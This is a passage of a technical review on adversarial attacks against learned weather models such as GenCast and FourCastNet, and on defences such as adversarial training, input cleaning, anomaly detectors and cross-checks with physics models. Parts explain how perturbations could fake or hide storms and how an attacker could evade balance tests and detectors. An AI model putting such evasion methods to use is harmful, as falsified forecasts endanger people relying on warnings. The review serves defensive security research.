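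The error-region definition is the right one for weather, but image researchers can seldom apply it because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, perturbed inputs usually come without correct labels. For a perturbed atmosphere, a physics-based model can supply an approximate answer. Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, did this for networks that imitate simpler physics programs, recalculating the correct solution during the attack. In one fluid-flow example, the network's error rose from 34.8 to 263.9 even when measured against the recalculated solution.

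### A cyclone near a fork in its track

A workable definition for a weather model *f* compares it with the atmosphere *G*, or in practice with a physics-based model. The model is robust at *X*, with tolerance τ, if every perturbation δ within the budget satisfies

‖*f*(*X* + δ) − *f*(*X*)‖ ≤ ‖*G*(*X* + δ) − *G*(*X*)‖ + τ.

In words, the forecast changes no more than the atmosphere would, within a stated tolerance.

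Suppose a cyclone is approaching a gap between two areas of high pressure. It will turn north through the gap if it is on one side of a dividing line and continue west if it is on the other. A perturbation shifts its starting position by 20 km, and the tolerance for its position five days later is 200 km.

| Case | Real change | Forecast change | Fixed limit of 200 km | Proposed definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
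| Model A, storm near the fork | 900 km | 850 km | Fails | Passes |
| Model B, storm near the fork | 900 km | 30 km | Passes | Passes |
| Model C, storm far from the fork | 30 km | 850 km | Fails | Fails |

The fixed limit rejects model A, which is a good model. The proposed definition accepts it and still rejects model C, which has spurious sensitivity. But it also accepts model B, which misses the fork altogether. To reject B, the two changes have to match in direction as well as size:

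‖[*f*(*X* + δ) − *f*(*X*)] − [*G*(*X* + δ) − *G*(*X*)]‖ ≤ τ.

The mismatch is then 870 km for model B. For model A, it is 50 km if both storms move the same way. Sun likewise requires the model and solver to change together, so the model's own sensitivity can still be large.

Image classifiers can have model B's fault too. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits until people read them differently, in one case turning a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Classifiers trained to resist small changes often kept the old label, and the more robust ones did so more often. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to be 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On digits altered by hand within that limit, its labels matched people's only 12% of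 the time.

Even the stricter definition penalises small model errors heavily very close to the fork. If a model puts the dividing line 15 km from its true position, a storm between the two lines can turn north in the forecast and west in reality, leaving the forecast hundreds of kilometres off. A fairer comparison starts both models from many positions within the analysis error and counts the northward tracks. If the storm's position is uncertain by 50 km and the true line runs through the middle of that range, half of the real storms would turn north, compared with 62% or 38% in the model, depending on which way its line is displaced.

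### Random noise and the worst case

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much random noise a classifier tolerates. If the boundary between two labels is nearly flat, random noise must be about √*d* times as large as the smallest harmful perturbation, where *d* is the number of inputs. An attacker who can search only *m* randomly chosen directions needs a perturbation √(*d*/*m*) times as large as the smallest one, which is only ten times as large when *m* is 1% of *d*. Experiments on image networks matched the formula. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same relation for several other kinds of noise.

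The finding that computed perturbations cause much larger errors than random ones carries over well to global weather models, because they have millions of inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested a model of hot nuclear matter whose only input is temperature, and random noise sometimes caused larger errors than the gradient-sign method. With one input, a random change goes in the direction an attacker would choose half the time, so the large gap disappears.

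The formula assumes noise that is equally likely in every direction. Noise that imitates real analysis errors is concentrated in fewer patterns, so it tests the model's response to those patterns more strictly but barely tests its response to the rest.

### Attacks designed for the defence

To establish robustness, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, so a single successful attack disproves the claim. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. They designed new attacks for each defence and broke six completely and one partly.

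Those seven defences had hidden the gradients. Small harmful perturbations still existed, but an attacker could no longer find them by following the gradient. Athalye and colleagues described three causes of hidden gradients, and all three occur in forecasting even when nobody intends a defence.

| Cause | Example in forecasting | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with no useful derivative | Thresholds in a cyclone tracker | Deng and colleagues' differentiable stand-in |
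| Randomness | GenCast's sampling | Averaging gradients over many draws |
| A very long chain of calculations | Rollout over many days | Vonich and Hakim's gradual lengthening of the forecast |

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a search is probably failing. One large step works better than many small ones, random trials find perturbations that the gradient-based search misses, or an attack with no size limit does not always succeed. The WAAPO attack on FourCastNet succeeded when it had no size limit, which by the last test shows only that the search worked.

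Hidden gradients are still the most common reason for incorrect claims of robustness, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (2025). DiffPure, for example, is a defence that adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with a diffusion model. Its developers reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. According to Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, two later evaluations with better gradients found about 46%, and a third that held the randomness fixed found 16.8%. Averaging over random draws, the usual way to handle this randomness, did not fully recover the best direction of attack.

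GenCast is also a diffusion model, and Imgrund and colleagues attacked it with approximate gradients, so a better search might show that it is more vulnerable than they found. The drop to 16.8% is less relevant, because to hold the noise fixed, an attacker would have to know in advance which random numbers the forecasting centre would use.

Anyone testing a defence for a weather model should therefore compute new perturbations against the defended model. *StablePDENet* (2026), which trains networks for physics problems to resist perturbations, includes a more limited test. It tests every network on the same perturbations, which were computed against an undefended network. The paper correctly describes this as a shared stability test, not a worst case for the defended network.

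Testing a defence properly may also be getting easier. In AutoAdvExBench, a language-model agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of the 51 that used researchers' original code. Those results date from March 2025, and coding agents have improved considerably since.

### The cost in accuracy

The most widely studied defence, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of 186 image classifiers trained this way with that of ordinary classifiers on unaltered pictures. The robust classifiers were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, depending on the pictures and the type of attack. In the best cases, they were only about 0.4 points more accurate. The most robust classifier for CIFAR-10 labelled 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly,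 5.9 points below the best ordinary one.

Making image classifiers more robust is known to reduce their accuracy, though the size of the loss varies widely. Mahendran and colleagues expect a larger loss in forecasting, where small changes in the input should often lead to very different weather, but they give no measurements. A drop in the percentage of correct labels also cannot be converted into degrees of forecast error or days of useful lead time.

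How much accuracy a network loses when it is made robust may depend on how developers define robustness. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer constant when the input changes slightly, which is wrong where a small change should lead to a very different forecast. Sun instead trained networks to match the physics solver's output for each perturbed input, and both their accuracy and their robustness improved. However, the test problems were much smaller than the global atmosphere, and the method needs new solver runs during training. For a global model, those runs would take far more computing than ordinary training on ERA5, which already contains the correct answers.

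### Real but fragile patterns

A perturbation may exploit a real pattern in the data rather than noise that the classifier has memorised. Tramèr and colleagues, drawing on work by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) and others, link a classifier's excessive sensitivity with its use of patterns that help predict the labels of new pictures but that a tiny change can reverse.

Something similar could happen in weather models. Suppose that in ERA5 a narrow band of moist air usually precedes heavy rain and almost always comes with winds that lift the air. A network could forecast well from the moisture alone without learning that the winds are also necessary. An attacker could then add a little moisture without the winds, and the network would forecast rain. This would be consistent with GraphCast's excessive sensitivity to moisture, but nobody has shown that it explains an attack.

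If it does, the distinction that Ueyama and colleagues draw between plausible changes to the atmosphere and perturbations that exploit model artefacts is too sharp, because one perturbation could be partly both. Meteorologists are better placed than image researchers to measure the two parts, because a physics-based model can estimate how much rain the extra moisture should produce, whereas no equation gives how much fur texture should matter in recognising a cat.

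### Certified radii

Some defences come with a proof that no perturbation within a certain radius can change the label. The most flexible method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. It treats the classifier as a black box, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, so in principle it would work for a yes-or-no question about a weather forecast. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the guaranteed radius as

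*r* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and *p*₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the second most common label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The radius is an upper bound on the perturbation's Euclidean length.

Suppose we ask whether FourCastNet forecasts a hurricane near Miami in five days. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in the model's standardised units, as in its developers' test, and the bounds are 99% for "no" and 1% for "yes". The radius is then 0.3 × 2.33, or 0.70. FourCastNet has 20.8 million inputs (721 × 1440 × 20), and a perturbation spread over more of them has to be smaller at each one to stay within the radius.

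| Inputs changed equally | Guaranteed change to each | As two-metre temperature |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.70 standard deviations | 15 °C |
| Two-metre temperature at all 1.04 million points | 0.0007 standard deviations | 0.014 °C |
| All 20.8 million | 0.00015 standard deviations | 0.003 °C |

The gradient-sign perturbation of FourCastNet changed every input value by 0.05 standard deviations, which gives it a length of about 228, more than 300 times the guaranteed radius. Extending the guarantee to a perturbation of that length, with the same probabilities, would take noise of 98 standard deviations, which would obliterate the initial condition. Running more forecasts helps very little. Even if 100,000 noisy forecasts all gave the same answer, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be only about 1.14.

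Guarantees also weaken with distance for small pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists earlier methods, the best of which certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at 3.0, with the radius measured as the sum of the absolute changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 input values, so the Euclidean radius of 0.70 would allow each to change by 0.013, about 80 times as much as each FourCastNet input. The main alternative to smoothing tracks the range of possible values through every layer, which Cullen and colleagues consider infeasible for complex networks or high-dimensional data.

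A robustness certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer will stay the same within a given radius of the input, not that the answer is correct. A classifier that always gives the same label would earn a certificate for every input. If an attacker has already altered the analysis, the certificate may cover the false forecast. Where small differences in the initial state lead to very different weather, a large certified radius would be a fault, because the forecast should change.

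### Where the comparison breaks down

*Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that models with continuous outputs have no natural margin at which an attack succeeds. An attack on an image classifier fails if the label stays the same, but an attack on a weather model that doesn't produce a false storm may still lower the forecast wind enough to mislead an electricity trader.

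A classifier also runs once, while a weather model runs repeatedly on its own output. The attacker therefore has to control a longer calculation, and forecasters can inspect every step of it. For example, a false hurricane on day five has to develop believably in the forecasts for days one to four.

The known physics gives defenders a reference and a way to look for unbalanced inputs, neither of which exists for photographs. But it does not make every large response suspicious. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) considers physics problems in which a slightly altered input hardly changes the true solution, so a network that responds strongly must be wrong. In the atmosphere, small changes can grow large over several days, so a weather model that responds strongly may be correct.

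An attacker can use the same altered photograph to fool a classifier indefinitely, but has to keep fooling a weather model as new analyses replace the old ones. With a new analysis every six hours, 20 more arrive before the end of a five-day forecast.

Finally, forecasters can check a forecast against the observed weather within days. This could expose a repeated attack even if each false forecast looked like an ordinary error. Suppose the normal errors in a city's temperature forecasts are independent with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and an attacker adds 1 °C every time. After 36 forecasts, the random error in the average is about 0.33 °C, so the added 1 °C is three times as large and stands out. The same check would expose a single false hurricane forecast only after people had evacuated.

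## Training, noise and input checks as defences

Researchers have proposed making learned weather models less sensitive to false input, cleaning the input, checking it for signs of tampering, and comparing forecasts from several models. They have tested few of these defences, and most of the tests did not involve a global weather model.

| Defence | Closest published test |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Networks that forecast wind power |
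| Random noise inside the model | Attack on GenCast, with no noise-free version for comparison |
| Cleaning the input with a generative model | Mainly pictures |
| Learned anomaly detectors | Attacked inputs for GraphCast and for a coarse, one-variable FourCastNet |
| Comparison with the previous forecast, balance tests | None |
| Comparison with a physics-based forecast | None against an attack |

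### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses perturbed copies of the training data and updates them as the network learns. It looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(*f*(*X* + δ; θ), *Y*) ],

where *Y* is the correct output for the unaltered input *X*, *S* is the set of permitted perturbations and E is the average over the training data. The inner search finds the perturbation that most increases the current network's error, and the outer one adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The software has to repeat the inner search at every update, because a perturbation that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

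Each step of the inner search takes a forward and a backward pass, about as much computation as an ordinary update, so training with *K* steps takes roughly *K* + 1 times as long. If *K* were 100, a model that normally trains in four weeks would need nearly eight years on the same computers. For GenCast, an ordinary update takes one network call in each direction, whereas the published two-day attack takes 400, so the factor would be about 400. A single gradient-sign step would only double the computation, but such attacks are much weaker than iterative ones, and the network might remain vulnerable to iterative attacks. Developers could also restrict adversarial training to the end of training. If it covered the last 5% of updates, with 100 steps each, total computation would rise about sixfold.

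No adversarially trained weather model, global or regional, appears to have been published. The nearest test, in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023), used two networks. One forecasts wind power for the whole of Germany from maps of forecast wind speed, and the other forecasts wind power for single wind farms in Australia. The attacker could change each wind speed by up to about 0.5 metres per second, using 100 steps of projected gradient descent. The table gives root-mean-square errors as a percentage of installed capacity.

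| Network and training | No attack | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| Germany, adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |
| Wind farms, ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| Wind farms, adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |

Adversarial training removed most of the German network's vulnerability. It also helped against attacks the network had not trained on, which aimed to produce a particular forecast, such as steadily rising power. Some of these attacks still succeeded, and the tests used the same perturbation budget as the training.

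Unlike most attack studies, this one also has a physical reference for how much the forecast should change. Heinrich and colleagues limited the perturbation so that the altered wind could change a common turbine's power by at most 10% of capacity. Even if the true power had followed the altered wind, the attacked German forecasts would still have been wrong by at least 36% of capacity on average. Most of the response was therefore spurious, and a defender would want to remove it.

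The German network takes in 42,500 wind speeds for each forecast hour, while the wind-farm network uses a short series for one site. The researchers suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference in vulnerability. If so, the German result is the better guide to global weather models, which have millions of inputs. The researchers also cite work on solar-power forecasts that measured the effects of untargeted attacks.

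Adversarial training increased the German network's error by 19% when there was no attack. If a weather model's error increased by the same proportion, and forecast errors doubled every 36 hours, its forecasts would lose about nine hours of useful lead time. A weather model could lose more accuracy than the German network did, because the atmosphere can amplify small differences, while wind power depends fairly simply on the wind.

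### Training that preserves real sensitivity

The formula above compares the forecast from the perturbed input with *Y*, the correct output for the original input. It therefore penalises a model for responding to the perturbation, even when the atmosphere would respond too. Mahendran and colleagues make this objection in their white paper for ECMWF, and they expect the resulting smoothing to make forecasts less accurate and less confident.

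Suppose two training storms start near a point where cyclone tracks fork, one 10 km on the side where storms turn north and the other 10 km on the side where they continue west. If perturbations can move a storm by 20 km, the network is trained on each starting position with both tracks as labels. A squared-error loss then favours a forecast between the two tracks, where neither storm went.

One proposal is to train only on perturbations that expose a specific weakness, where a small change alters the forecast greatly but should not. Another is to add training examples close to the boundary between extreme events and ordinary weather, which might help the model place that boundary more accurately. Both would require substantial computing, and the second could reduce accuracy elsewhere.

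To apply the narrower proposal, developers need to know which responses are wrong. They could run a physics-based model from each perturbed state and train on its result instead of *Y*, as Sun did for much simpler physical systems. Finding and checking each perturbation this way might take only about twice as much computing as finding it alone. NOAA's learned model uses about 0.3% of the computing of its physics-based one, so one physics-based forecast takes about as much computing as 300 learned ones. A 100-step search for a perturbation takes about the same amount, if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one.

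The proposal in Deng and colleagues' FABLE study is less careful. They suggest, but did not test, adding their perturbed inputs to the training data, paired with the "true model forecasts". If these are the forecasts from the original inputs, the network would learn to ignore the perturbations, including any that should change the forecast.

Imgrund and colleagues did not try adversarial training on a global model, and they expect it to be too expensive or to make forecasts worse. They recommend that developers at least measure both accuracy and robustness to attacks. Even a modest gain in robustness could help, because the variance a perturbation adds is proportional to the square of its size. If an attacker needed perturbations twice as large to create an extreme, the added variance would quadruple, and the team's idealised variance test would catch nearly all the attacks on wind and temperature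 instead of about 3%.

### Noise in training and sampling

Adding random noise to the training inputs takes hardly any extra computing. For a squared-error loss and small, independent noise with standard deviation *s*, the average loss rises by approximately

*s*² × Σ*g*ᵢ²,

where *g* is the gradient of the forecast with respect to the input. Noise training thus discourages large gradients, but only weakly, because with *N* inputs a computed perturbation can change the forecast √*N* times as much as noise of the same root-mean-square size.

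By the earlier estimate, random noise as large as the background error might change GenCast's temperature forecast for a city by only 0.1 °C. If the forecast's usual error is 2 °C, the noise raises the squared error from 4 to 4.01. Training on such noise would therefore hardly change the weights that make the model vulnerable.

The wind-power results are consistent with this. Random noise left the German network's error unchanged, while an attack with the same limit on each wind speed increased it almost ninefold.

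Current probabilistic models already use random noise, but to represent uncertainty in the forecast rather than to defend against perturbed inputs. GenCast's training adds noise to the future weather that the network has to reconstruct, not to the two states from which the forecast starts. The network therefore does not learn to tolerate errors in the analysis. FGN and the ensemble version of AIFS also use random numbers to produce different forecasts from one initial condition.

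GenCast's sampling noise did not prevent the attack, but nobody appears to have measured how much it reduced the effect of the worst perturbation. This would be easiest to measure in a one-call model, where researchers could attack the same network first with fixed random numbers and then with varying ones.

A forecasting centre could also add noise to the analysis before running the model, as it already does to create an ensemble. For a small perturbation δ and noise η, the forecast changes by approximately *g*·δ + *g*·η. Averaging over many members removes *g*·η but leaves *g*·δ, the false signal. Only noise large enough to change how the model responds would remove that signal.

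### Cleaning the input

A generative model could clean the analysis before the weather model uses it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known version of this defence, DiffPure, for images. DiffPure adds noise to hide the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to restore, ideally, only what belongs in a normal image.

The noise level is hard to choose because too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much removes real content, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains. *NADD* (2026) illustrates the second problem with data that form two groups, where a sample from one group can end up in the other after enough noise. If a cyclone could follow either of two tracks, cleaning the weather analysis could likewise switch it from the correct track to the false one.

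The GenCast perturbations show how severe this trade-off could be. At the largest budget, typical changes are about 0.07 of the background error, which across 10 million values gives the perturbation a Euclidean length of about 220 background errors. The noise at each value would have to be about that large to make the altered and original states statistically hard to distinguish, and it would erase the weather signal. Much less noise could be enough if the perturbation is an unlikely pattern under the diffusion model. Cleaning would then probably remove rough or unbalanced perturbations, but might leave smooth, balanced ones.

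Cleaning also changes analyses that nobody has attacked. If the analysis error is 1 °C and cleaning adds an independent error of 0.5 °C, the total error rises by 12%. This shortens lead time by about six hours if errors double every 36 hours.

Liu and Wei mention versions of the cleaning method for sound and three-dimensional shapes, but no published test appears to cover weather inputs. Such a test should let the attacker take the cleaning into account when searching for a perturbation. DiffPure's reported robustness on images fell greatly in evaluations that allowed this.

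### Comparing the analysis with forecasts and physics

Weather services already reject observations that disagree too much with neighbouring ones, earlier ones or the short-range forecast. Imgrund and colleagues point out that these rules are meant for natural errors, not for small changes chosen to do the most harm. A similar check on the finished analysis would still be useful. It could flag any value that differs from the previous short-range forecast by more than, say, six times the background error.

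WAAPO's typical change over South America is about 12 °C, so if the background error there is 1 °C, the check would flag it. The check would probably also catch the most extreme altered heights in the cyclone attack on GraphCast. It would miss the typical GenCast perturbation, but it would stop an attacker from concentrating the whole budget at a few points. These are estimates, because no attack study has tested such a check on the analysis.

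Mahendran and colleagues suggest tests for a shift in the distribution of the input values, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This test would not detect the GenCast attack if applied directly to a temperature map. If the temperatures have a standard deviation of 21 °C, random changes of 0.07 °C create a gap of about one millionth, but with 65,160 grid points, a gap must reach about 0.005 to be significant at the 5% level. If the centre instead applied the test to differences from the short-range forecast, the gap would be about 0.0006, still roughly nine times too small.

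Balance tests look for changes in one variable without matching changes in the others. For example, a program can calculate the thickness of each layer from its temperature and compare it with the heights in the analysis. This should expose the cyclone attack, which moved the 500 hPa surface without moving the 400 hPa surface. Imgrund and colleagues consider such tests promising because their own attack does not enforce physical relations, though real analyses do not obey them exactly either. An attacker who knew of the test could add an imbalance penalty to the attack's loss function. The test would still limit the perturbations available to the attacker, but experiments would be needed to show whether enough harmful ones remained.

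### Learned anomaly detectors

A learned detector scores how unusual each input is. In their cyclone study, Deng and colleagues assume that the defender trains one only on unaltered historical data. Their own detector, based on the main patterns in ordinary inputs, flagged three of ten attacked inputs for GraphCast.

In a larger test, the FABLE study by Deng and colleagues compared three detectors on global temperature inputs for the retrained FourCastNet. The first uses principal component analysis (PCA), like the detector in the cyclone study. The second, an isolation forest, splits the data at random values and flags inputs that end up alone after only a few splits. The third, the local outlier factor, flags inputs that lie farther from their neighbours than those neighbours do from theirs.

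| Share of inputs flagged | PCA | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 7% | 95% | 53% |
| Projected gradient descent | 12% | 98% | 60% |
| Gradient sign | 36% | 100% | 94% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unaltered inputs (inferred) | 3 to 4% | about 50% | about 30% |

The last row comes from the published precision, the share of alarms that were correct. The isolation forest's precision was 65% on FABLE's attacks, so it raised about 51 false alarms for every 95 correct ones. If the test contained equal numbers of attacked and unaltered inputs, the detector flagged about half of the unaltered ones.

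The isolation forest separated perturbed from unperturbed inputs better than the other detectors Deng and colleagues tested, and they conclude that detection requires methods like it. However, it scored 0.77 on the paper's combined measure of precision and detection, and a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.67. A stricter threshold might give a more useful balance, but the published table covers only one threshold for each detector. The attacker also made no attempt to evade detection beyond keeping the perturbations small and realistic.

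A centre that makes four analyses a day produces 1,460 a year. The isolation forest would raise about two false alarms a day. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise 73 a year. If that detector caught three in ten attacks and one attack occurred each year, only about one alarm in 240 would be real, and forecasters would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Limiting false alarms to one a year would require a false-alarm rate below 0.07%.

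False alarms would also tend to come during extreme weather. A detector trained on past weather flags rare inputs, and extreme weather is rare by definition, as Imgrund and colleagues point out. Suppose 1% of analyses contain an exceptional storm, and the detector flags 60% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. It would raise about 16 false alarms a year, nine of them during exceptional storms. If the centre withheld every flagged forecast, it would often withhold them when people most needed a warning.

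A detector that examines differences from the short-range forecast would avoid some of these alarms, because a storm that the forecast predicted would produce only a small difference. It would still flag storms that intensify unexpectedly. A change to the assimilation system, like ECMWF's in May 2026, could set off either kind of detector until developers retrained it.

### Cross-checks with other models

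A forecasting centre could run a physics-based model as a check whenever a learned one forecasts an extreme event, which would keep most of the savings in computing. Imgrund and colleagues object that this would not catch an attack that hides a storm, because a forecast of ordinary weather would not trigger the check. They also point out that disagreement between the models would not prove an attack, since learned models sometimes forecast an extreme correctly before physics-based ones do.

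Running both models every time answers the first objection. This gives up the computational savings, but ECMWF and NOAA already run both, so it requires little extra computation for them. Imgrund and colleagues reject hybrid systems in general as inadequate, but their argument about hidden storms applies only to selective checks.

Comparing forecasts from two models can show forecasters where to look, but they would need other evidence to recognise an attack. Suppose the models' temperature errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 2 °C. The difference between the two forecasts then has a standard deviation of 2.8 °C, so a false warming of 10 °C in one of them would stand out for a single city. But a centre comparing forecasts for 1,000 cities four times a day would see, on average, between one and two differences of that size daily without any attack. The number would probably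 be higher in practice, because real forecast errors include more large values than this calculation assumes.

ECMWF's two models start from the same analysis, so a perturbation to it that grows through a real instability of the atmosphere could make both forecasts wrong.

Adding more learned models takes little computing. Mahendran and colleagues suggest that no perturbation small enough to escape notice may be able to fool all the models at once, and that an attack on some of them would at least widen the spread of the forecasts. However, an attacker could search for a perturbation that works on several models, and models trained on the same data may share faults. A centre could also start its learned model from another centre's analysis, which should reveal a change to one centre's grid but might not reveal falsified satellite data that both centres use.

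Imgrund and colleagues also suggest using only trusted observations for military and space operations, although this would reduce accuracy somewhat. A less drastic option would be to prepare one extra analysis without a suspect source and compare the resulting forecast with the usual one. Data assimilation would account for most of the computing. The forecasts would differ even without an attack, because one used less information.

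### Whether to delay deployment

Imgrund and colleagues argue that weather services should delay the large-scale use of learned models unless they can fully trust their data. Their reasons are that small perturbations can create or hide dangerous weather in GenCast's forecasts, that an ideal statistical test misses most of the smaller perturbations, and that no certifiably robust weather model exists. Because a hidden hurricane could cost many lives, they think services should act before a real attack occurs.

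The main argument against delaying the use of learned models is that delay would also lead to deaths if the models give better warnings. Imgrund and colleagues themselves describe GenCast as more accurate than the leading physics-based ensemble, including for extreme events. The harm from an attack is more speculative, because the experiments altered the finished input grid rather than the observations used to build it, and Mahendran and colleagues knew of no attack on an operational system.

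The conditions for ending the delay are also unrealistic. Global forecasts depend on satellites from many countries, and no centre can be certain that nobody has tampered with any of the sources. A robustness certificate would be undesirable where the atmosphere is unstable. Physics-based models use the same data without such a certificate, though they are harder to attack.

The proposal came largely too late. ECMWF's learned model was already operational when Imgrund and colleagues presented their attack, and the American and German weather services have since introduced their own. The argument is stronger against retiring physics-based models than against running learned ones alongside them. If services run both, they can still use the learned models' better forecasts, and comparing the two could reveal a storm hidden by an attack.

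Mahendran and colleagues recommend monitoring, access controls and regular tests by teams who try to break the system, but do not call for a delay. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be protected against inputs designed to cause mistakes. According to the white paper, the Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting because official warnings are a matter for national governments. The white paper proposes voluntary codes of conduct with similar security requirements.

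### What a convincing defence test would report

A convincing test of a defence would compute new perturbations against the whole defended system, including any cleaning or detection. The search for these perturbations should continue until further steps no longer help. Heinrich and colleagues chose a number of steps that they could double without making the attack more successful. For a probabilistic model, the search should also average over many random draws.

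The researchers would state perturbation budgets in degrees and metres per second as well as in standardised units. They would also report the share of attacks that succeeded at each budget, because an average can hide a few cases where the defence failed completely. If 300 independent attacks all failed, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attacks would succeed. They should test attacks that hide real storms separately from attacks that create false ones, because a defence may stop only one kind.

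Researchers would run a physics-based model from a sample of the same perturbed states to show that the defended model had not simply become insensitive to changes in its input. The defended model should still respond where the physics-based one does. Researchers would also report forecast errors without an attack over at least a full year, with separate figures for extreme events, because a small average loss of accuracy could hide much worse hurricane forecasts.

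A detector needs a long test on unaltered analyses. To show with 95% confidence that it raises less than one false alarm a year, it would have to run on about three years of analyses (4,380) without an alarm. ERA5 covers enough years for this test, but a detector for operational use would also need testing on analyses from the current system.

Mahendran and colleagues note that no standard benchmarks exist for such attacks. The public code for the GenCast attack would be a reasonable starting point if researchers adapted it to each defence. Publishing the defended model's weights would let other groups look for attacks its developers missed.
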